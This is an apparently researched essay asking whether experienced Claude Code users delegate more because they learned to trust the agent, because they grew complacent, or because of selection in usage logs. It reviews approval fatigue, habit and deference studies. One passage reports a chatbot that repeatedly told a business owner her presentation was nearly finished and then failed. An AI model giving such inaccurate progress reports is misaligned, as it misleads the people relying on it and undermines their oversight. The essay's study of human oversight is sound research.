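# Do experienced users learn to trust AI agents, or do trusting users stay? Separating learned trust from user selection in usage logs

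## What the logs show and why it can be read in three ways

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by editing files or running commands on a user's computer. Many people now use agents to write software, and each must decide how closely to supervise the work. A user can make the agent ask before each action, or let it run and look at the result. Companies that operate agents log these choices. Logs from Claude Code, a widely used agent made by the AI company Anthropic, show that more experienced users let it act without approval more often than beginners do.

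Three explanations fit these numbers. The most natural is that people learn to trust the agent by working with it. Users may also simply have stopped checking, or wary users may have quit while trusting ones stayed. The difference matters in practice because experienced users' habits are evidence that an agent should have the autonomy they give it only if those habits are based on what the users have seen of its work.

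### What an agent log contains

A session is one continuous piece of work with the agent, made up of turns. A turn is the agent's work from a user's message until it finishes, has a question, or is stopped by the user. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had opted into recording. In the transcripts, the agent spends its turns reading and editing files, running shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and writing text to the user. Most sessions are short. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which drew on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that a typical session had about four turns, with around ten actions by the agent in each.

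Claude Code can also export data to a customer's own monitoring systems. Anthropic's *Monitoring*, the documentation for that feature, describes what these logs can contain. Every record includes a user identifier and normally a session identifier. When the agent needs permission for an action, the log records whether the action was accepted or rejected and how that was decided: the user approved it once, approved it and asked not to be prompted again, rejected it, or dismissed the prompt, or a setting decided without a prompt. Other records show which model was running, whether each action succeeded, and when the permission mode changed. The mode most relevant to trust is full auto-approve, in which the agent acts without asking the user to approve each action. An interruption, by contrast, is when the user stops the agent while it is working.

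These records can be misread, both on who approved an action and on how experienced a user is. When a user answers "don't ask again", that decision is logged as the user's, but in ordinary interactive use every later action under the same rule is logged as approved by a setting. The label for settings also covers an employer's policy, so a long run of automatic approvals may reflect a choice by the user or by the user's administrator. The anonymous user identifier is stored in a file on the user's machine, and a user who deletes the file gets a new identifier. Unless the analyst can use the account identifier instead, an experienced user then counts as a beginner.

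The log does not record how reliable the user thinks the agent is. The closest measure is an occasional survey in which users rate how Claude did in the session just past.

### The February 2026 study

The figures behind the claim about experienced users come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published on 18 February 2026. For its two curves on experience, the company used all interactive Claude Code sessions from users who signed up after 19 September 2025. It measured experience by a user's number of previous sessions.

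Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions. Among users who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. It rose gradually, by about five percentage points with each doubling of the session count.

More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. At four turns per session, that is roughly one interruption every three sessions for an experienced user and one every five for a beginner. Anthropic had its model Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. In another 7%, the user had received enough help to carry on alone. An interruption therefore doesn't always mean that the user caught a mistake.

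In a separate study, Baumann and colleagues found interruptions in 3.5% to 5.2% of Claude Code turns, depending on how much of the committed code the agent had written. That is close to Anthropic's figure for beginners, even though these developers were early adopters. The overall rate held steady over the months observed, but each user's own rate could still have climbed with experience if newcomers kept arriving. Users corrected the agent far more often after it had finished than by interrupting it. After about 46% of prompts, they corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure once it was done.

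A third figure comes from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December, the average number of human interventions in their Claude Code sessions fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This figure and the rising interruption rate measure different things, so they do not contradict each other. Five interventions per session is more than ten times what the interruption rate implies for ordinary users, so either the staff's sessions were far longer or "intervention" covers much more than pressing stop. The staff figure also tracks change over calendar months, during which the agent was improving, and does not sort people by experience, so it is equally consistent with growing trust and with a better agent.

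Anthropic interprets the approval curve as suggesting "a steady accumulation of trust", and the two curves together as showing a change in how people supervise. A beginner who approves actions one at a time has little need to interrupt, because they can reject an action when prompted. An experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something goes wrong. On this view, the rising interruptions are a sign that experienced users still actively monitor the agent.

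Anthropic attached several substantial caveats. Claude Code at that time required manual approval by default, so part of the rise may come from users adjusting the settings to their preferences as they got to know the product. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which would need more human input and so more interruptions. Software is unusually easy to supervise because people can run it to see whether it works. The user population was also changing quickly, with the number of Claude Code users doubling between January and mid-February 2026. Anthropic raised this last point about a separate measure, the length of the agent's turns, but it applies equally to any average taken over users.

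### The curves do not follow a fixed group

The curve can rise from 20% to 40% even if no individual user changes their behavior, because its two ends average over different groups. The left end includes nearly everyone who tried the product, while the right end includes only those who reached 750 sessions. Those users were unusually active. To reach 750 sessions in the 152 days from 19 September 2025 to the day of publication, a user had to average about five a day.

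A user who opened the agent twice a week would have had about 43 sessions after five months, and would still be counted among the "newer" users. Measuring experience in sessions therefore mixes how long someone has used the agent with how often they use it. If people who use an agent five times a day were more willing from the start to let it run, the curve would slope upward even if no user changed their habits. Statisticians call this a composition effect, meaning that an average changes because it covers different people. Infrequent users are missing from the right end of the curve even if they never quit. Users who quit are missing too, which adds a distortion known as survivorship bias.

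Anthropic has described this problem in connection with another product, its chat service Claude.ai. Its March 2026 Economic Index report (Anthropic, 2026) compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with all other Claude.ai users. Anthropic warned that the longer-standing users are self-selected and may have differed from the start. They may, for example, be programmers who adopted Claude early. People who signed up a year earlier but have since stopped using Claude do not appear in the data, so those who do appear may be the ones for whom it worked.

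That report also found that long-standing Claude.ai users delegated less. They were much less likely to hand over a whole task with a single directive, and more likely to go back and forth. Delegating in a chat differs from switching off approval prompts, and that report measured experience in months since signing up, while the February study measured it in sessions. Still, the result shows that familiarity with an AI system doesn't always lead people to hand more over to it.

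### Trust, delegation and calibrated trust

Describing the behaviour in these logs as "trust" is already an inference. The standard account of how trust relates to behaviour comes from research on autopilots, ship navigation and factory control, reviewed in *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004). The review treats reliance as a behaviour and trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Beliefs about the machine shape this attitude, which shapes an intention that the person acts on if circumstances allow. Trust therefore guides reliance but does not completely determine it. Workload, the user's confidence in their own skill and the effort it takes to switch the automation on also affect reliance.

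For analyzing logs, trust can be defined simply as the user's belief about how well the agent will do, and delegation as letting the agent act without prior approval. The main measure of delegation is the share of sessions in full auto-approve. Trust and delegation can change independently. A developer may trust the agent but still approve every action because company policy requires it. Another may distrust it but let it run freely in a scratch copy of the project, where mistakes do no harm. Effort also affects delegation differently than in the older research, where switching the machine on could be more trouble than it was worth. With approval prompts, withholding permission takes more effort than granting it, so a tired user may delegate more without trusting the agent more.

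Trust is calibrated when it matches the agent's reliability on the task at hand. Lee and See call trust that exceeds reliability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. In their example of overtrust, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let it drift off course for 24 hours, relying on a faulty navigation system, until it ran aground. In their example of distrust, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. They add that trust should be specific, varying with how well the machine performs each function. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent succeeds in 95 of 100 attempts at writing tests and in 60 of 100 attempts at moving a database. A user who expects success about 78% of the time on every task is right on average, but will watch the tests too closely and the database too little.

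Full auto-approve is a crude way for users to express a belief of that kind, because it covers every action in the session. They can also write standing rules that let only some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one such rule. Sessions outside full auto-approve can therefore also involve considerable delegation, so the 20% and 40% in the February study are best treated as lower bounds on delegation.

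### Three explanations and their rivals

The first explanation is learning. Users find out how reliable the agent is, and where, by working with it, and they hand over more as they gather evidence. The second is complacency. Users get used to the agent and check its work less than they should, given how often it makes errors and how serious those errors are. The third is selection. People who trusted the agent from the start use it more and stay longer, so average trust rises with experience even though no individual user's trust has changed.

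All three readings attribute the rise in delegation to the users. Delegation could also rise for reasons that have little to do with them, and at least three such causes were present during the period the logs cover.

**Better models.** A beginner's sessions can fall anywhere in the period covered by the February data, but a user with hundreds of sessions is likely to appear late in it, because sessions take time to accumulate. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, in the middle of that period, so the most experienced users did more of their recorded work with newer models than beginners did. If an agent makes fewer mistakes, a sensible user will supervise it less, however long they have been using it. However, Anthropic points out that the longest turns lengthened smoothly across model releases, without the jumps that better capability alone would produce.

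**Product changes.** When manual approval was the default, users had to discover full auto-approve before they could use it. Someone who trusted the agent completely from the first hour but only found the setting in the sixtieth session adds to the upward slope without having learned anything about the agent's reliability. Anthropic announced that from 14 August 2026, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in "auto mode", in which an automated classifier reviews each action in the user's place and blocks those that look dangerous. Users who had pinned another default kept it. The change came too late to affect the February figures, but it makes later data hard to compare with them, because a session without approval prompts used to mean that the user had usually chosen to skip them, and on those plans it may now mean only that the user kept the default.

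Users may supervise an agent differently over time because they give it different tasks. Anthropic found that between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while operating software rose from 14% to 21% and writing and data analysis roughly doubled to about 20%. The estimated value of the average session, based on what the work would cost on a freelance marketplace, rose by 27%. The February study also examined data from Anthropic's programming interface, which other companies use to build their own agents. There, a human was involved in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. One explanation Anthropic offers is that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. If users give the agent longer jobs over time, they may turn off approval prompts for that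 reason alone. Harder jobs also need more correction, so the same shift could raise the interruption rate.

These causes don't exclude one another, and the February curves may well reflect some of each, but the curves can't show how much each contributes. Estimating that requires answering narrower questions. The first is whether the same person delegates more in their five-hundredth session than in their fiftieth. Learning and complacency both require such a change, while selection can produce the curves without it. The second is what the users who left would have done had they stayed, since tracking individuals provides no data on them after they leave. The third is what caused any change in a user's behavior, since a new model, a new default or a new kind of work that arrived in the same weeks could explain it instead of the user's own experience.

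The remaining question is whether users delegate more where the agent does well and less where it fails. Automatic approvals can rise in the same way for a user who has learned how reliable the agent is and for one who has stopped checking its work, but the two should respond differently after the agent makes a mistake.

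## The case that users learn how far to trust the agent

Checking an agent's work takes time, and a user who has seen it get something right many times has less reason to check. On the learning view, full auto-approve rose from 20% to 40% of sessions because many users came to check less as they gained experience. This view is easiest to test as a model with one rule for when a check is worth making and another for how each check changes the user's belief about the agent's reliability.

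### A model of the learner

A sensible user skips a check when the chance of an error, multiplied by the harm it would do, is smaller than the effort of checking. As an invented example, suppose a check takes 1 minute and always catches an error, while an uncaught error takes 20 minutes to repair. If the user expects the agent to get the next action right with probability p, skipping the check adds an average of 20 × (1 − p) minutes of repair time, which is less than 1 minute when p is above 95%.

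A Beta distribution, a standard way of representing uncertainty about a success rate, can describe the user's belief. Someone with a Beta(8,2) belief (also invented) starts out as if they had already seen the agent succeed eight times and fail twice, so they expect it to succeed 80% of the time. Each success they check adds one to the 8, and each error adds one to the 2. After n checked actions with k errors,

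expected reliability = (8 + n − k) / (10 + n).

If the agent makes no errors, the user's estimate of its reliability reaches exactly 95% after 30 checks, and they stop checking after the 31st. With one error, they stop after the 51st, and each further error adds 20 checks. If an error is R times as bad for the user as doing a check, they stop once n exceeds (2 + k) × R − 10, where n is the number of checks and k is the number of errors found.

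This kind of model has a precedent in robotics. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) represented a person's trust in a robot as a Beta distribution and updated it after every task the robot completed. Fitting the model to an individual required that person to report their trust. Users of coding agents rarely report theirs, so an analyst with only logs has to test the model's predictions about behaviour.

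### What the model predicts in logs

For a user with the same starting belief who has seen no errors so far, the table shows the effect of an error on the next action.

| Actions checked, all correct | Expected reliability | After an error on the next action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| 10 | 90.0% | 85.7% |
| 30 | 95.0% | 92.7% |
| 100 | 98.2% | 97.3% |
| 200 | 99.0% | 98.6% |

The user's expectation rises quickly at first and then levels off. The first ten checks raise it by ten percentage points, while the ten checks after the hundredth add less than a fifth of a point.

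Early errors matter more than late ones, even though the formula gives the same belief after one error in fifty checks wherever the error falls. An early error comes while the user is still checking, so they see it and keep checking for longer. A late error may go unseen because the user has stopped checking. Even if they notice it, their response depends on how much evidence they already have. If someone stopped checking after 31 good actions and then hits an error, their belief drops to 92.9% and they should check another 19 actions. If someone has watched 100 good actions, their belief drops only to 97.3%, so they have no reason to change anything and are not necessarily careless if they don't react.

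Under this model, users also develop the task-specific trust that Lee and See recommend, because a careful learner tracks the agent's performance separately for each kind of work and because errors do more harm in some tasks than in others. Logs would show such a user letting the agent run freely on some jobs, approving its actions on others, and checking again when the work became unfamiliar.

The model's timescale looks too short. A typical Claude Code session contains about 40 actions, so a user who checked each one would reach the required 31 before the end of the first session. The curve in the February study was still climbing at 750 sessions. A defender can reply that errors often lose users far more than 20 minutes. If an error loses 1,000 times as much time as a check takes (R = 1,000), the user needs to see 1,991 flawless actions, or about 50 sessions. Each doubling of R roughly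 doubles the evidence needed, so if about 5% of users fall between any value of R and its double, each doubling of experience will lead another 5% of users to stop checking. That is roughly the shape Anthropic reported. But it requires a very reliable agent, since a user with R at 1,000 will soon resume checking unless the agent errs less than once in 1,000 actions. The spread of R is also an assumption chosen to fit the curve, so the fit is weak evidence for learning.

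In this model, delegation can also rise while belief stays the same. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, respondents wanted agents to be reliable before giving them more autonomy, but also bounded, observable and reversible. Limiting what an agent can access and being able to undo its actions make errors less harmful, so users gain less from checking its work.

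### Evidence from people who know the work

Anthropic's June 2026 study of Claude Code provides the largest body of evidence that people hand over more work where the agent does better. It covers 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people. Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise on a five-point scale, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct them. The rating applies only to the task at hand, so a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner, and an accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce counts as an expert.

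In a typical novice session, each prompt led to about five actions by the agent, compared with 12 in an expert session. Much of that gap reflects differences in the people and their work. When Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, the value of the task, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up the expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 40%, compared with a raw gap of 140%.

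The agent also succeeded more often for these users. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if Claude judged that the user had achieved their aim and there was hard evidence, such as passing tests or committed code. Novice sessions met this standard 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for sessions rated intermediate or higher. These figures compare sessions with the same kind of work, task value, month and subject, and separate software workers from everyone else. Among sessions that ran into trouble, the verified success rate rose from 4% for novices to 15% for experts. Novices abandoned 19% of these sessions, meaning the session failed without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

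Learning should eventually produce this pattern, in which users hand over more work per instruction on tasks where the agent is more likely to succeed. But the study doesn't show that anyone learned. It measures expertise at the task rather than experience with the agent, so a user rated as an expert may have been new to Claude Code. Actions per prompt measure how much work an instruction sets off, not whether the user approved each step. The ratings are also somewhat circular, because Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcript, and a smooth session may have made the user look more expert.

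Work experience is also different from experience with the agent. Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied developers at 1,000 organisations that use Cursor, a programming tool that added an agent in November 2024. He found that developers with 6.6 more years of work experience accepted the agent's code 6% more often, even after controls for role, sector and seniority, according to *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* in the newsletter Research-Driven Engineering Leadership. With autocomplete, which offers suggestions as the developer types, less experienced developers accepted more. Work experience therefore doesn't simply make people more accepting of whatever an AI system offers.

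A high acceptance rate does not prove that users judge the agent's code well. Designers accepted the code 14% more often than engineers did, and they are presumably less able to find its faults. Sarkar's comparison of 24 organisations that had Cursor with eight that did not offers some reassurance. Weekly code merges rose by 39% after the agent became the default, with no significant change over six months in how often teams reversed merged code.

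Other studies of experienced developers also find selective trust. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), based on 13 field observations and a survey of 99 experienced developers, concluded that professionals do not "vibe code", or trust the AI instead of carefully reviewing its code. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) analyzed 6,819 agent-written code changes that open-source projects had accepted. Core developers mainly gave agents documentation and testing, while peripheral developers used them for a wider range of work and tended to merge changes even when verification was incomplete. The two groups accepted changes in similar ways, which does not fit well with Sarkar's result. But the sample left out rejected changes, so it cannot show how often either group rejected them.

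A small experiment conflicts with Anthropic's study. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026), 20 professionals at a technology company had 30 minutes to do the same data-analysis task with the same agent. The experts more often broke the problem down and steered the agent, while the novices more often handed over substantive decisions. People who trusted the agent more at the outset finished more confident in their output (a rank correlation of 0.68), but graders did not find their work any better. Some of the conflict comes from measurement, since an expert can keep the important decisions and still write an instruction that sets off a long chain of actions. The task was also deliberately hard to verify, whereas much software work comes with tests. Even so, the lack of a relation between trust and quality in this group counts against the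 idea that trust came from accurate knowledge of what the agent could do.

### Evidence from people getting to know the agent

To test whether users learn how far to trust an agent, a study has to follow the same people as they use it. *DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this on a small scale with an agent that organises seminars by email. Ten people used it on two consecutive days to schedule four simulated speakers. Their reported reliance on the agent rose from 4.90 to 5.75 on a seven-point scale. One participant described something close to the learning model, expecting to intervene less "if it can demonstrate that it's consistently able to do it correctly".

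Their comfort also varied by task, as the model predicts. Comfort with letting the agent draft emails rose from about 5.7 to 6.8. Comfort with letting it send them as well, where a mistake could embarrass the user, started at about 3 and reached only 4.3. For emails asking a speaker to clarify something, comfort with letting the agent send them unreviewed did not change significantly. Participants felt that those emails required judgement they could not easily write down as a rule.

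The same ten people answered throughout, so a change in who was being averaged can't explain the rise, but improvements in the agent could. DoubleAgents turned users' edits into rules and email templates that it applied the next day, so it probably became more reliable for them. The study had no comparison group using a version that stayed the same. The ratings also record how comfortable people said they were, and Ma and colleagues found that stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how involved people stayed in the work. When two organisers later used DoubleAgents to run real events, they kept the right to approve every action.

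Longer studies of other AI systems give this view some support. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026) summarises work by Patricia Kahr and colleagues in which people made repeated legal decisions with AI advice, and their trust depended on the AI's accuracy and the timing of its errors. In a field study by the same group, logistics experts came to trust a planning system over time while recognising its imperfections. Kahr's team concluded that performance mattered, but so did transparency, consistency and the experts' own values, which the Beta model does not represent. De Jong notes that most research on AI-assisted decisions covers a single session, which helps explain why there is so little direct evidence of learning.

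Surveys can reach more people, but usually only once. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) surveyed 171 agent users and 65 non-users and found that trust rose with intensity of use, though not strongly. The survey compares different people, so it has the same weakness as the February curve.

### A user who stops checking may stop learning

In this model, users get their evidence about the agent by checking its work. A user who stops checking therefore stops getting evidence, and may keep a wrong belief about the agent even after reasoning correctly from what they saw. This is awkward for the model's defenders.

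With the same invented figures, if an agent gets only 90% of actions right, not checking loses the user an average of 2 minutes per action, so they should keep spending 1 minute on each check. But about 4% of users will see 31 good actions in a row at the start and stop checking. Their belief is wrong even though they reasoned correctly from what they saw. The users who have stopped checking will therefore include some who were merely lucky, and more sessions won't correct their belief if they never check again. A user who is too pessimistic about a good agent keeps checking, and so eventually sees enough evidence to correct their belief.

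Defenders of this view can point out that users who turn off approvals can still discover the agent's mistakes, because programs crash, tests fail, and users read the finished work. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, after nearly half of their prompts, users pushed back once the agent had finished. A user who thinks ahead would also keep making occasional checks, because a check improves later decisions as well as the current one. Checking that falls to a low level and stays there would fit this kind of learning better than checking that stops entirely.

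However, the errors that surface without checking are a biased sample. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that an agent gets 92% of actions right and that half of its errors surface this way. The user sees a 96% success rate, concludes that checking isn't worth it, and will still think so after 10,000 actions. With experience, the user's estimate of the agent's reliability approaches the visible success rate, which can stay above the real one indefinitely.

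The data-analysis task set by Ma and colleagues shows how an error can stay hidden. Participants had to predict which employees would leave a company, using data that didn't record who had left. By default, the agent made up the missing outcome from some of the data and then predicted it from the same data, so its reported accuracy of around 90% was meaningless. Eleven of the 20 notebooks contained this error. Two experts but no novices realised that their model was circular.

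Checking an agent's work doesn't help much if the user can't judge it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers tended to trust agents in areas that were new to them. One shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit", but admitted that he wasn't qualified to judge Go. In the model's terms, he added a success to his tally each time without having tested anything. Other developers gave the same prompt to two agents and trusted the answer more if the agents agreed. Agreement is useful evidence only to the extent that the agents make different mistakes.

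### Users may be learning to give better instructions

In practice, an agent's reliability depends partly on the user. Someone who learns to describe a job precisely, or to agree on a plan before the agent writes any code, gets fewer errors from the same agent. The model omits this effect and treats reliability as a fixed number that the user gradually discovers.

Several studies suggest that this kind of learning matters. Research-Driven Engineering Leadership reports that in Sarkar's data, more experienced developers were more likely to send planning messages before asking for code, and users who planned first accepted more of the agent's output. LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025) quotes Sarkar describing the new work as "the semantic activity of instructing and evaluating agents". *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026),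 an industrial trial, found no overall benefit from an agent across two test days and named the developers' inexperience with agents as a major factor. By the second day, the gap in code quality and readability between work with and without the agent had narrowed, though the gap in functionality mostly remained. Users can also store what they have learned. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that 26.6% of users of Codex, OpenAI's agent, use "skills", which are reusable instructions for complex work.

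The resulting trust can still be justified. If a user's better instructions raise the agent's reliability from 90% to 97%, that user can reasonably check its work less. But their habits are weak evidence of how much freedom the same agent should have with a beginner, for whom it would be only 90% reliable.

It also complicates the arithmetic. A user might see five errors in the first 50 checks while learning how to write instructions, and none afterwards. Under the formula, they would keep checking until the 131st action, because the early errors still count in full after their cause is gone. A real learner would discount old evidence and stop checking sooner.

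Logs could help separate the two kinds of learning. A user who has only learned how good the agent is should delegate more but write similar prompts and succeed about as often. A user who has learned to instruct it should plan more, make more specific requests and correct the agent less, and their success rate should rise at about the same time as delegation. Long-standing users of Claude's chat service succeed more often than newcomers, but survivorship bias could equally explain that.

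### People who keep using AI they consider unreliable

*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) challenges this case in a different way. The study drew on diaries, home and office visits and long interviews with 51 daily users of AI chatbots in the United States, Germany and Singapore in 2025. People kept using chatbots after serious failures if they felt that AI made them more capable. One business owner asked a chatbot for an investor presentation. It told her several times that the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she went on using it. The researchers concluded that repeat use did not require reliable performance, and that trust had not built up step by step from good results. They saw enthusiasm rise sharply early on, and later errors did little to reduce it.

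A defender of the learning view can reasonably reply that using a tool and leaving it unchecked are separate decisions. A chatbot that is wrong a third of the time may still be worth asking if the user checks its answers. The model concerns the decision to check. One participant, a salesman, described the model's rule when he said he accepted a small chance of error as long as the impact of being wrong was fairly low. The study also recruited people who were already daily users, so it missed anyone who had quit because of errors. And its participants mostly used chatbots, where a bad answer has no effect until someone acts on it, while an agent can delete a file.

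The reply works less well for a medical student in the study who asked a chatbot for investment advice. The chatbot invented a key figure, and he noticed only after a long exchange. He said the mistake had not made him more cautious, because he had never trusted the chatbot. An error would not surprise someone who expects errors, but by the model's rule, a person with that belief and money at stake should have been checking the figures all along.

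## The case that users stop checking

A user who checks less over time may have learned that the agent is reliable, or may just be used to the agent. On the complacency view, fatigue and habit caused most of the rise in full auto-approve, and the rise might have been much the same with a worse agent. Researchers who study pilots and plant operators described this problem long before AI agents existed.

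### Complacency in automation research

The usual reference is *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a 2010 review by the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey. In their definition, a person monitoring an automated system is complacent only if they check it less often than some standard requires and performance suffers as a result, so infrequent checking alone isn't enough.

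The review treats complacency as a problem of attention more than of laziness. It appears mainly when people have other work to do at the same time. If a machine rarely fails, people who look away from it nearly always get their other work done without anything going wrong, so a long run of correct behaviour rewards inattention. In experiments, people missed more failures when automation had been consistently reliable than when its reliability varied.

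Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. That makes sense if practice with a reliable machine consists mostly of looking for faults and finding none. The Transmitter describes a medical example in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled readers found fewer of the difficult cancers when they used the software.

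*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports similar evidence from 36 people who each oversaw a coding agent on six tasks. Two tasks contained a silent (easy to miss) defect, two contained a blatant one, and two had none. Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. People who often delegated long tasks to AI did no better than the others, so previous experience had not already produced this improvement. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that people felt confident while missing silent defects because they ran generic checks that could not expose the fault. Four of the six tasks contained a defect, so participants had far more reason to be suspicious than most users do.

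### Approval fatigue

A user who approves each action may see dozens of prompts in a session. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this leads to "approval fatigue," in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. It reports that users accept 93% of prompts. Anthropic does not say how many users or prompts this figure covers, over what period, or how many accepted actions were mistakes.

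Fatigue can also lead users to get rid of the prompts. Anthropic found that many users had written blanket rules for convenience, allowing any shell command or any script in a language such as Python to run without approval. These commands can do the most damage, and Anthropic suspends such rules when a user enters auto mode. Someone who writes such a rule just to avoid clicking will appear in the log as delegating more. Since users answer more prompts with every session, fatigue could make delegation rise over time without any learning.

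Developers also report checking less. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) combined interviews with a survey of software practitioners. One interviewee paid less attention to permission requests as the requests became familiar, and less still under time pressure. Another felt that following the agent too closely would turn them from "a user benefiting from AI" into "more of a maintainer of AI". In the survey, 31.8% of respondents said they paid less attention after the agent had performed reliably several times. This could equally mean that they had learned how reliable the agent was, unless they relaxed more than its reliability justified.

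Users who turn off the prompts can still watch the agent as it runs, but people find that hard to keep up. Pipeline Mag's *Showing Users an Agent's Hidden Decisions Costs Effort* (2026), an article the site labels as AI-generated, summarises interviews that Google DeepMind held with 12 people. Ten watched agents to catch errors, and 11 drifted off to other work, seven of them to their phones or social media, so at least nine did both. One daily user said of watching a run, "I don't know what it's doing", and later, "I basically trust it." This user trusts the agent without much evidence, but 12 interviews can't show how common such trust is or whether it grows with use.

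Some of the decline in checking may reflect how much agents produce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, agents at the company were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. People with that much output have to choose what to read, and the company's employees have started building tools to help them monitor the rest. Skipping some output is reasonable in this situation, but it becomes complacency when people skip the parts where an error would do the most harm.

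### Habits that carry over

Habit could lead users to delegate more even if they never tired of approval prompts. A user might turn off approvals for a harmless job and leave them off for the next one without deciding that it was safe. If this happened often, the share of sessions in full auto-approve would rise gradually with experience.

The closest experimental evidence comes from chatbots. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran three studies with 2,691 participants on small tasks such as adding 27 and 56. In the first, people used a chatbot on 47% of tasks, whereas a separate group had predicted 33%. In the second, people expected the chatbot to save them 56 seconds per task, but the measured saving was under 8 seconds and not statistically significant. On the easier tasks, the chatbot made them 10 seconds slower.

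The third study, with 592 participants, tested whether using AI leads people to use it more. Yu and colleagues randomly assigned people to do two tasks with the chatbot, do two tasks alone, or fill in a personality questionnaire. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose to use the chatbot. People who had started with the chatbot used it on 44.5% of these tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. Working alone did not reduce chatbot use relative to the questionnaire group, so the difference came from having used AI.

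Using the chatbot also made people's beliefs less accurate. Those who had started with it were less likely to agree that working alone was faster, although it was faster on these easy tasks. This is a problem for the learning view, according to which use should correct mistaken beliefs. Users had no comparison in these tasks, since someone who asks a chatbot to add two numbers doesn't find out how long it would have taken to add them alone.

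However, both parts of the experiment took place in one sitting, so it does not show that the habit lasts until the next day. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that people may simply have kept doing what they were already doing. Choosing to use a chatbot is also different from failing to check an agent. The experiment makes it plausible that the habit carries over between agent sessions, but only a study of the same users across sessions can show whether it does.

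### Deference to the agent's framing

Even users who read everything can let the agent decide for them. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the important decisions. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this in a randomized trial, reported in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, the paper behind that article. They asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what causes what, to use Claude Code to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative. The analysts had to estimate whether an advisory programme had made farms more productive, and recommend expanding or ending it.

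*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists four choices in the analysis, each with two defensible options. Analysts had to decide whether to measure yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, whether to compare farms' levels of output or their changes over time, which farms to include, and how to weight them. For each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent made the best honest case for that option, and the analysts didn't know about the coin flip.

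The analysts took the agent's side 86% of the time, against 50% expected by chance. The share choosing an option was 72 percentage points higher when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. The direct effect on the final recommendation was much smaller, at 17 points, and not statistically significant (p = 0.069). But in an exploratory analysis, the agent's positions on the four earlier choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

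The analysts seldom acknowledged the agent's influence. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that on 77% of decisions the agent gave its view before the analyst had formed one. On 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked for alternatives. Analysts who already had a view switched sides 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. Another news report, 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), adds that none of research experience, self-rated expertise or lower trust in AI reliably reduced the agent's influence.

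This does not prove complacency in the strict sense, because both options were defensible and following the agent was not a mistake. Accepting its help may even have been wise. 凤凰网 reports that 6% of the analyses done with the agent had serious flaws, compared with 55% of those done without it, and that the analyses done with it took a median of 65 minutes instead of 90. But the analysts gave up their independence. A reviewer who looks only for errors will approve a defensible choice, whoever made it, so an expert's approval is weak evidence that the expert would have chosen the same thing.

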